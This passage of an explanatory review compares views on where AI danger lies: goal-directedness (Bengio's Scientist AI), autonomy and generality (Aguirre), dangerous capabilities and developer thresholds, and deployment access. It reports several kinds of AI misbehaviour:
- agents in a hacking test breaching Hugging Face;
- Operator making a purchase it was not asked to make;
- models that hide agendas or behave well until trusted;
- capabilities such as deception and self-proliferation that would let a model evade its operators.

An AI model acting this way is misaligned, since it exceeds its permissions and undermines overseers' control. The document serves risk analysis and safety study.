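Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency differently, into intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the danger, and therefore that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

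They define goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. A designer can therefore easily introduce a preference without thinking of it as a goal.

### How Scientist AI would work

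Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. The design keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and sharply restricts affordances, the ways the system can act on the world. They think removing any one of these three should be enough, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure can fail.

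The system has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that explain a body of data and gives each one a weight. A theory gains weight if it makes the data likely, and loses weight if it takes many bits to write down. The second part, an inference machine, receives a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. To do this, it averages over the theories according to their weights. In symbols:

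$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here D is the data, T is a theory, L(T) is the theory's length in bits, X is the question and Y is a possible answer. As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. That length depends on the language used to write the theory, and Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of language as an open question.

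Nobody could add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The world model can be much smaller than the inference machine. In Go, for example, the world model is the rules, which fit on a page, but playing well requires a large network. Once the system has a good world model, it can generate as many practice questions as its computing budget allows and train the inference machine on them.

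The world model also separates what people write from what is true. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system treats it only as evidence that somebody wrote it. The sentence's truth is one possible reason it was written, and the writer's motives are another. A language model that learns to continue text as people do lacks this built-in separation, so it can repeat a common falsehood or imitate a liar.

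The Scientist AI's training would give no reward for changing the world. A reinforcement learning agent can raise its score by acting on its surroundings, and if it can reach the mechanism that issues the reward, it may raise its score most by taking control of that mechanism. The Scientist AI would instead learn by adjusting its parameters to fit a fixed body of data, which its answers cannot alter. It would also answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, so it would have nowhere to keep a long-term plan.

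Bengio and colleagues share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about training that rewards success. They also distrust training that imitates humans, because people deceive one another and try to preserve themselves. They depart from the intelligence view in thinking that a system can become highly competent without either kind of training.

Science seems to require action, because someone has to run experiments. In the proposal, the system would suggest experiments, favouring those that would do most to narrow down the competing theories, and people would carry them out. The results would join the data for the next round.

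Even a system that only predicts can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may persuade people to vote for her, while a forecast of defeat may keep her supporters at home. Either forecast would then come true, so the predictor would in effect choose the winner. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system for the probability in an imagined world where the forecast has no effect. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has read it, and its readers may want to know about the real one.

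The training objective also doesn't determine the answer to a contradictory question. The probability of an answer given some condition is a ratio, and if the condition is impossible, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Any number would then satisfy the objective, so a hidden goal could influence which one the system returns. The proposed system would refuse contradictory questions and those with extremely improbable premises.

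### A guardrail for agents

The same machinery could check the actions of a system that does have goals. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

Suppose an agent running a chemical plant is about to open a valve, and the operators have set the limit on the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000. The guardrail assigns a 95% probability to the theory that the pipe behind the valve is sound, which would make opening the valve harmless, and 5% to the theory that the pipe has corroded. If it has corroded, opening the valve would cause a dangerous leak one time in 100. The overall probability of harm is therefore 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The guardrail blocks the action because this is five times the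 limit. A system that considered only the more likely theory would have put the risk at zero and allowed the action.

The limit applies to each action separately, but an agent may take thousands. If the plant's agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent risk just below the limit, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be about 63%. Operators would have to set the limit based on the number of actions, or keep a running total of the risk.

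The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find an action whose danger the guardrail can't recognise. The proposal therefore depends on the success of the larger project, because only a very strong Scientist AI could guard a very strong agent. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models, which would offer weaker assurance because those models learned by imitating people.

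It is uncertain how far the full design can scale. When Bengio and colleagues published it, researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only in particular domains, with theories so short that a network much smaller than a frontier model could generate them. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose research follows Bengio's proposals, now works on the design and aims to build non-agentic AI that speeds up discovery, oversees agents and helps people understand AI risks. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The donation brings a test closer, but the case for the design's safety still rests mainly on argument.

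### Autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties

Carlsmith's conditions and Bengio's account of agency both include something like a goal, which is hard to observe from outside. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) relies on properties that are easier to observe. He argues that the danger is most acute when a system combines high autonomy, high generality (the breadth of tasks it can do) and high intelligence (its competence at them). He thinks only humans have had this combination so far, and that it would let machines replace people wholesale.

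He defines when each property counts as "strong". Autonomy is strong if a system can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks with many steps or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

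In Singapore in 2026, more than a hundred researchers and officials from 13 countries used the same scheme when they agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Some of the examples below come from Aguirre, and others come from the Singapore group.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic mower | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | No | Yes |
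| A future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023 | No | Yes | No |

The self-driving car acts without supervision and drives better than anyone. A failure could kill people, but the car poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it can do nothing except drive. A very able and general oracle would lack only autonomy. Aguirre would allow both kinds of system under careful management, and he bases a scheme of risk tiers and legal liability on how many of these properties a system has to a high degree. He calls AI that stays under human control "Tool AI", though it can still do harm. He compares the difference between a tool and an uncontrollable system to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

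The Singapore group links each property to a way of limiting it. Developers can reduce autonomy by sandboxing an agent, which restricts how it can affect the outside world. They can reduce generality with "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in a high-risk domain. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for work that doesn't need a strong one.

The tests are rough. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and many video games without being given their rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That leaves it only one property, autonomy, short of the danger zone. Yet more autonomy would hardly make MuZero a threat to humanity, since it has learned only about games. It lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Aguirre's "generality" does not distinguish between playing a wide range of games and having a broad understanding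 of the world.

The properties are also less independent in practice than the table suggests. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He mentions two possible remedies, training models with poor planning ability and building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make a system somewhat less useful, because people often consult an expert to find out what to do.

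He also suggests combining several components into a larger system that people can monitor, citing Drexler's services as a model. No component would come close to having all three properties, and only the whole system would be both very general and very capable. Safety would then depend on whether people really control how the components work together.

### Where goals could come back

If someone asks an excellent predictor what a brilliant and ambitious agent would do next, the answer is the agent's plan. The predictor has no goals, but anyone who follows the plan acts as the agent would. A short program could do this automatically by repeatedly asking the question, carrying out the answer and adding the result to the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their system into an agent this way, on purpose or by accident.

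Starting each question afresh doesn't protect against this, because the surrounding program provides the memory. The Scientist AI paper instead proposes having another copy of the AI screen questions and answers and withhold the dangerous ones, and it adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. The screen can work while a responsible developer runs the system, but someone who steals the model could leave it out. Aguirre's test for autonomy accounts for this risk by including what people could easily turn a system into, so a capable oracle might not qualify as safe even if it has never taken an action.

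A plan can also contain steps that its reader never wanted. Suppose a company asks for the plan most likely to bring a new drug to market within a year. Gathering money, hiding bad results and weakening the regulator might all raise the chance of success. The plan can include these steps even if the system that wrote it does not have power as a goal, because they help complete the task. Bengio and colleagues grant that requests for plans could bring back these risks even without a reward. They rely on the guardrail to reject harmful plans, while Karnofsky would rely on the user to read plans and refuse harmful ones. Both safeguards weaken as plans become harder to understand.

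A subtler objection is that even choosing how to compute an answer looks like pursuing a goal. No computer can examine every theory, so a good predictor has to select which theories to consider, which calculations to run and when to stop. To select well, it has to favour computations that lead to accurate answers. If its goal were accuracy over the long run, it would have reason to make the world more predictable or to obtain more computers.

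The answer depends on what the preference is about. A search through theories can be as purposeful as a chess engine's search through moves and still concern nothing outside the computer. The Scientist AI's training would reward it for fitting the data better, but never for making the world easier to predict. That is a good answer for a system that does exactly what its training objective specifies. But a real network only approximates the objective, and one that predicted well to serve some other goal could score just as highly during training.

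Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think such a network unlikely. First, a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, and even ten extra bits cut its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. Second, the network has limited capacity, so using any of it for plotting would make its predictions worse elsewhere. These are reasons to expect few hidden agendas, but they don't rule them out. The first argument applies most directly to the theories in the world model, and less directly to the network that approximates the answers. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

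Even if the design works and the system has no goals, its users still do. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use a Scientist AI to design bioweapons or to write propaganda tailored to particular voters. Aguirre points out that a rich criminal can already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but has to find a team and persuade its members to do something plainly illegal and wrong. A capable, obedient machine removes that obstacle. Without goals of its own, it would refuse a harmful request only if its developers had added safeguards.

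Removing goals and autonomy therefore reduces the risk that people lose control of a system, but it does little to prevent misuse. Aguirre would improve the safeguards and restrict which powerful models developers may release for anyone to modify, since users can probably remove the built-in protections. How strict those restrictions need to be depends on what each model can help someone do.

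## The view that danger comes from particular capabilities

Terrorists already have goals and mainly lack the means to achieve them. Even well-funded groups that want to cause extreme harm often fail. A system that supplied the means could therefore contribute to a catastrophe even if it had no goals, took no actions and worked in only one field. On this view, precautions should depend on what a system can do in a few domains, such as weapons and hacking, regardless of who supplies the goal.

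### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, laid out the approach that large developers now follow. The group, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models both for capabilities that could cause extreme harm and for the propensity to use them harmfully. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

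Shevlane and colleagues treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues harmful aims of its own. In the framework of means, inclination and opportunity, this sets inclination to 1. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a developer can't control the intentions of everyone who will use a model. They also expected tests of a model's own intentions to be the hardest to build, because the tests would have to show that it behaves well in a very wide range of situations. A developer could still release a model that counts as dangerous under this rule, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

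"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities. Cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion and political strategy are useful to anyone who wants to threaten or control others. A model skilled at AI development could build other dangerous systems. The remaining four would help a model evade its operators: deception, long-term planning, situational awareness (knowing that it is a model, and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping and paying for its own computers). The list leaves out generally useful skills such as understanding text. Nearly every harmful plan would need these skills, but including them would make the list start to resemble a measure of general intelligence.

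A model can help carry out a harmful plan without having every capability the plan requires, since its user may supply the missing ones or hire people who can. This makes it hard to conclude that a model is safe just because it fails at one step.

A model that refuses dangerous requests can look incapable, so evaluators also test versions from before safety training. They try different prompts, train the model further and connect it to tools. One early Google DeepMind test of manipulation was a game, "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that nobody has found the right way to bring it out. The language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first.

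Tests for dangerous capabilities can themselves do harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. In 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### A drug-discovery model with one sign reversed

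*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and colleagues, describes a clear case of a dangerous narrow system. The company used software that proposed new molecules and scored them higher for their predicted effect on a disease and lower for their predicted toxicity, which steered the search towards safe medicines.

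For a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the team turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's cut-off. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not make any of the molecules.

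Like making a chess engine play to lose, the change reversed the goal and left the skill intact. The software had no autonomy and no knowledge outside chemistry. In Aguirre's scheme it would count as strong only in intelligence, like AlphaFold, and it meets neither of Carlsmith's conditions about planning and awareness of power. In a real attack, the intent to harm would have come entirely from the person who changed the score.

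The experiment provides less evidence about how likely such an attack is. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and an attacker would still have to make the substance, survive making it and deliver it. Known chemical weapons are already deadly enough, so most attackers are probably not held back by a lack of new ideas. The software supplied one part of the means for an attack, and its value to an attacker would depend on whether they lacked that part.

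### The debate over biological design models

Biological design models learn from protein structures or genetic sequences and propose new ones. They could help an expert design something that doesn't exist in nature, though they can't coach a beginner through laboratory work as a chatbot might. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test these models before release and concentrate on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They draw on biologists' decades of experience in judging which research is both useful and dangerous. Under this approach, most uses of the models would need no special precautions.

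In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could help design simple structures such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, King and colleagues (2025) reported 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the team used a known virus as a template, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Academies' conclusion, but it did show that design tools were moving from single molecules to whole genomes.

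Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested a different safeguard in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence resembles a known danger. The team used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that the screening software missed many of the new versions. The design models therefore weakened a defence that relied on resemblance to known threats. After an upgrade to address this weakness, the software caught about 97% of the new versions most likely to work.

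By 2026 the dispute had extended to training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a policy article in the journal *Science*, proposes restricting access to the small share of biological data that would do most to give models dangerous abilities. This would make work harder for researchers who need the same data for vaccines and treatments. The case for the restrictions is strongest if attackers get stuck at the design step, and weaker if they mostly fail at laboratory work.

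### How developers turn capabilities into risk tiers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger precautions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

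| Domain | Developer and level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Anthropic, lower | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons of a known kind that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetted access for exempt users, searches for ways around the filters, protection against theft |
| Chemical and biological | Anthropic, higher | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
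| Chemical and biological | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Chemical and biological | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; a safety case before release |
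| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | As for High above, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal | A halt, as above |
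| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; a safety case |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind, exploratory | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of harm | Security level 2+; a safety case |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Monitoring of all critical development work, alignment assessments, outside review |
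| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research | A halt, as above |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security level 4; a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a deployment is acceptably safe. The security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, based on the strongest attackers a developer could stop from stealing a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

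OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the three companies gives a figure for how much help with weapons a model must provide before that help counts.

The companies state the baseline against which they measure a model's help. OpenAI's biological threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. Because the baseline is fixed, small improvements from one model to the next add up and can eventually cross a threshold. Google DeepMind partly gives up this advantage when it chooses safeguards. It may accept a release more readily if a rival's public model already has the same capability and weaker protections, because the release then adds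 less risk.

The companies also disagree about which domains belong on the list. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons in a category for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The thresholds also cover more than capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds combines all the main ideas about where danger lies, because it applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

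These are mostly promises that companies make to themselves and can change. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but rivals can use it too, and if they all do, no developer will pause.

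### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI gave its first public warning about Astra, a model it had not yet released, on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that threshold.

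Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through the defenses of both.

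The Critical threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In tests where users tried to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors would have to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the Critical designation. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already revising the framework.

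### One biological judgement, from the lower threshold to the higher

Anthropic's decisions about biology show how a developer acts on less direct evidence. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, the company treated the model as having reached the lower chemical and biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic can treat a model this way without proof that it has reached the threshold. The company first turned on the matching protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger.

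In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. To cross it, the model would have to be able to replace one of the few hundred top specialists for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon in question would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

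His doubt is reasonable. Evaluators can give novices a model and watch them attempt harmless laboratory tasks, but nobody can safely ask a team to develop a new weapon and see whether it succeeds. Evaluators have to infer whether a model would help such a team from partial tests and expert opinion.

If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's own plan would have required the company to extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most likely routes to a weapon. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter: developers should be able to stop even well-funded attackers from misusing or stealing the model, which probably means security close to RAND's level 4. Wrongly concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold would therefore delay the warning to governments, but it would affect Anthropic's own safeguards less than the gap between the two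 thresholds suggests.

### Do high scores make novices more dangerous?

Language models do very well on written tests of biology. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. If this kind of knowledge is what novices lack, a chatbot should make them much more capable.

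Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to perform tasks in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus. The team registered its plan in advance and mainly measured how many people completed a core set of tasks.

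Only four people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the group with the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

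The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Because so few people finished, a standard calculation puts the success rate the assisted group would have needed at about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models could have doubled the completion rate without the trial reliably detecting it.

Small improvements can also compound over a long procedure. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four independent steps, and so about a 6% chance of completing all four. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all four more than doubles, to about 13%.

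The laboratory result and the test scores are compatible because they measure different things. A written question describes the problem and includes the details that matter, but a novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. A model can therefore answer written questions better than a virologist and still fail to pass that skill on to a beginner.

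For the capability view, this means a high score shouldn't count as proof of increased danger. But the trial can't show that current models are safe, because it tested models from mid-2025. It also has little relevance to Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns trained scientists who already have the manual skills. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, so developers will often have to make decisions about a new model before anyone has tested it in a laboratory.

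### Capabilities that nobody has listed

A list of dangerous capabilities can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable model might find routes to its goals that people did not foresee, and that some abilities appear only in larger models, so testing smaller models does not reveal them.

The way companies choose which capabilities to track can make the problem worse. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other things, it can identify a path to severe harm and measure the capability with tests. Those conditions are sensible for a threshold that triggers costly safeguards, but they leave out the dangers that people understand least. OpenAI places some of these, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in its category for further research.

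Defenders of the approach reply that developers can revise the lists. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and looks for new risk domains. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks, but a few months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Revision works best for dangers when developers can notice some sign of them before they do serious damage.

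A better reply is that there are only so many ways to cause a catastrophe. An unfamiliar plan would probably still involve a weapon, a break-in, the manipulation of many people, or control of a lot of money and computing power. By testing for these abilities, evaluators could find that a model is dangerous even if nobody had imagined the plan. This argument is most convincing for human attackers, because their methods have a long history. It is less convincing for a system that understands the world better than its evaluators do.

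Measuring general ability can help to fill the gap. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another round of dangerous-capability tests. A large jump in benchmark scores could also prompt a search for dangers that aren't yet on the list. But general benchmarks would not reveal the danger of a narrow system such as the drug-discovery software, which would have failed almost any test of general ability both before and after its owners reversed the score.

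## The view that danger comes from access and deployment

Suppose someone asks a language model to write a persuasive email to an accountant. The email might advertise office furniture, or it might be one step in a fraud in which other programs first collect personal details about the accountant and later use her stolen password. The model does the same work in both cases and may have no way to distinguish them. Testing its capabilities won't distinguish them either. People who think danger comes from access and deployment conclude that risk depends on the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and can't be determined from the model alone.

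Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, use a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to explain why training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak defence against misuse. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but think people can manage it with the same kinds of controls they use for other powerful technologies.

### Intelligence and power

Kapoor and Narayanan think the property to watch is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In this sense, a crude program that controls the gates of a dam has far more power than a brilliant adviser whom everyone ignores.

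Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People would lose control only if capable systems first gained a great deal of power and then used it against people's interests. Those who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Kapoor and Narayanan focus on preventing the first step, because they don't trust alignment as the main defence and think people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

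Kapoor and Narayanan are confident largely because organisations normally make a system prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before it ran a factory. For systems that pass such trials, they recommend ordinary engineering methods. The security principle of least privilege, for example, gives a program or an employee only the access that a task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and good design lets people reverse what it has done. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver tends to stop checking properly, or the firm loses out to less careful rivals.

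Early trials are good at catching a robot that steals paperclips, but much worse at catching a system that behaves well until it has more access. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They may be right, but their case then depends on how well detection works.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, also disputes the picture of careful adoption. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. One example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a habit that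 spread mostly without any decision by their hospitals.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best counterexample is the self-driving car. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. But they concede that social media did not follow this pattern, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Firms therefore have most reason to limit an agent's access until it has proved reliable when its mistakes are easy to trace back to them.

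### The argument after another year of progress

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, restated the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. An AI that improved its own design would not gain a bank account or a licence to practise medicine by doing so. Rapid progress in capabilities is therefore not evidence against their view, and they have continued to acknowledge such progress. In May 2026, they and three colleagues criticised Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900, noting that the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long. They still considered the project further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human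 help.

The same month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they dealt with a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Organisations adopt a technology slowly, which gives them time to limit what it can access, but attackers skip that process. A criminal who downloads a model deploys it himself and can connect it to any tools he likes.

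Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means strengthening the targets and improving their ability to recover. Email filters can stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and companies that make DNA can screen orders whether or not AI helped design the sequence. They also cite programs that search software for flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been free for anyone to use. These programs became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best models gains little time.

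Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it well. Such a delay would help against a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra. But some of the repairs fall to schools, hospitals and small public agencies that currently lack the capacity to make them. Relying on resilience also means accepting part of the capability view, because when the attacker supplies the access, the model's capabilities largely determine how much harder the defenders' job becomes.

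### Sorting deployments instead of models

A responsible organisation that deploys an AI system needs a way to decide how much access to allow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose one in the *Loss of Control Playbook*. They would ideally sort systems by capabilities and propensities, but argue that officials can't yet do this for loss of control.

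Experts don't agree on which capabilities a system would need. The *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both mention deception and self-replication, but only the report also lists persuasion and hacking. Researchers disagree about whether a model would have to be able to copy itself to survive outside its developer's control. Nobody can say precisely at what level each capability becomes dangerous, or how to count several moderate capabilities that are dangerous together.

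Stix and colleagues also objected that companies' thresholds measured different things. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was based on whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's was based on how much a model had sped up progress. This objection is weaker now that both companies' 2026 frameworks include the full replacement of researchers at similar cost, but the problem of combinations remains.

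Stix and colleagues would instead look at three things that people can inspect from outside. The first is the deployment context, which combines the use with the place. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps select its targets. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if complexity or time pressure could let the failure spread before people respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would rule out whatever the benefits and safeguards. (The EU's AI Act also sorts many systems by use.)

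A permission authorises an agent to use an affordance in a certain way. For example, an agent with access to a social media site might be permitted to read it but not to post. For each affordance, a deployer should check whether the task needs it, consider every action it makes possible, and then use permissions to rule out as many harmful actions as possible. Some affordances lead to others. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or wider rights.

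An incident with OpenAI's agent Operator illustrates the difference between what an agent is trained to do and what its permissions allow. A user asked Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases. The training presumably made such mistakes rarer, but Operator could make this one only because it was able to pay.

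The main advantage of this approach is that a deployer can check an agent's permissions today, without first finding out what goals the model has. Permissions limit what the agent can easily do, but they are a poor guide to what it is likely to do, so two agents with identical permissions can pose very different risks.

### From permissions to a list of controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) turns a similar idea into a procedure for organisations that run agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The paper's Agentic Risk and Capability framework covers an agent's components (the model, its tools, instructions and memory), the design of the whole system, including access controls and monitoring, and the agent's "capabilities".

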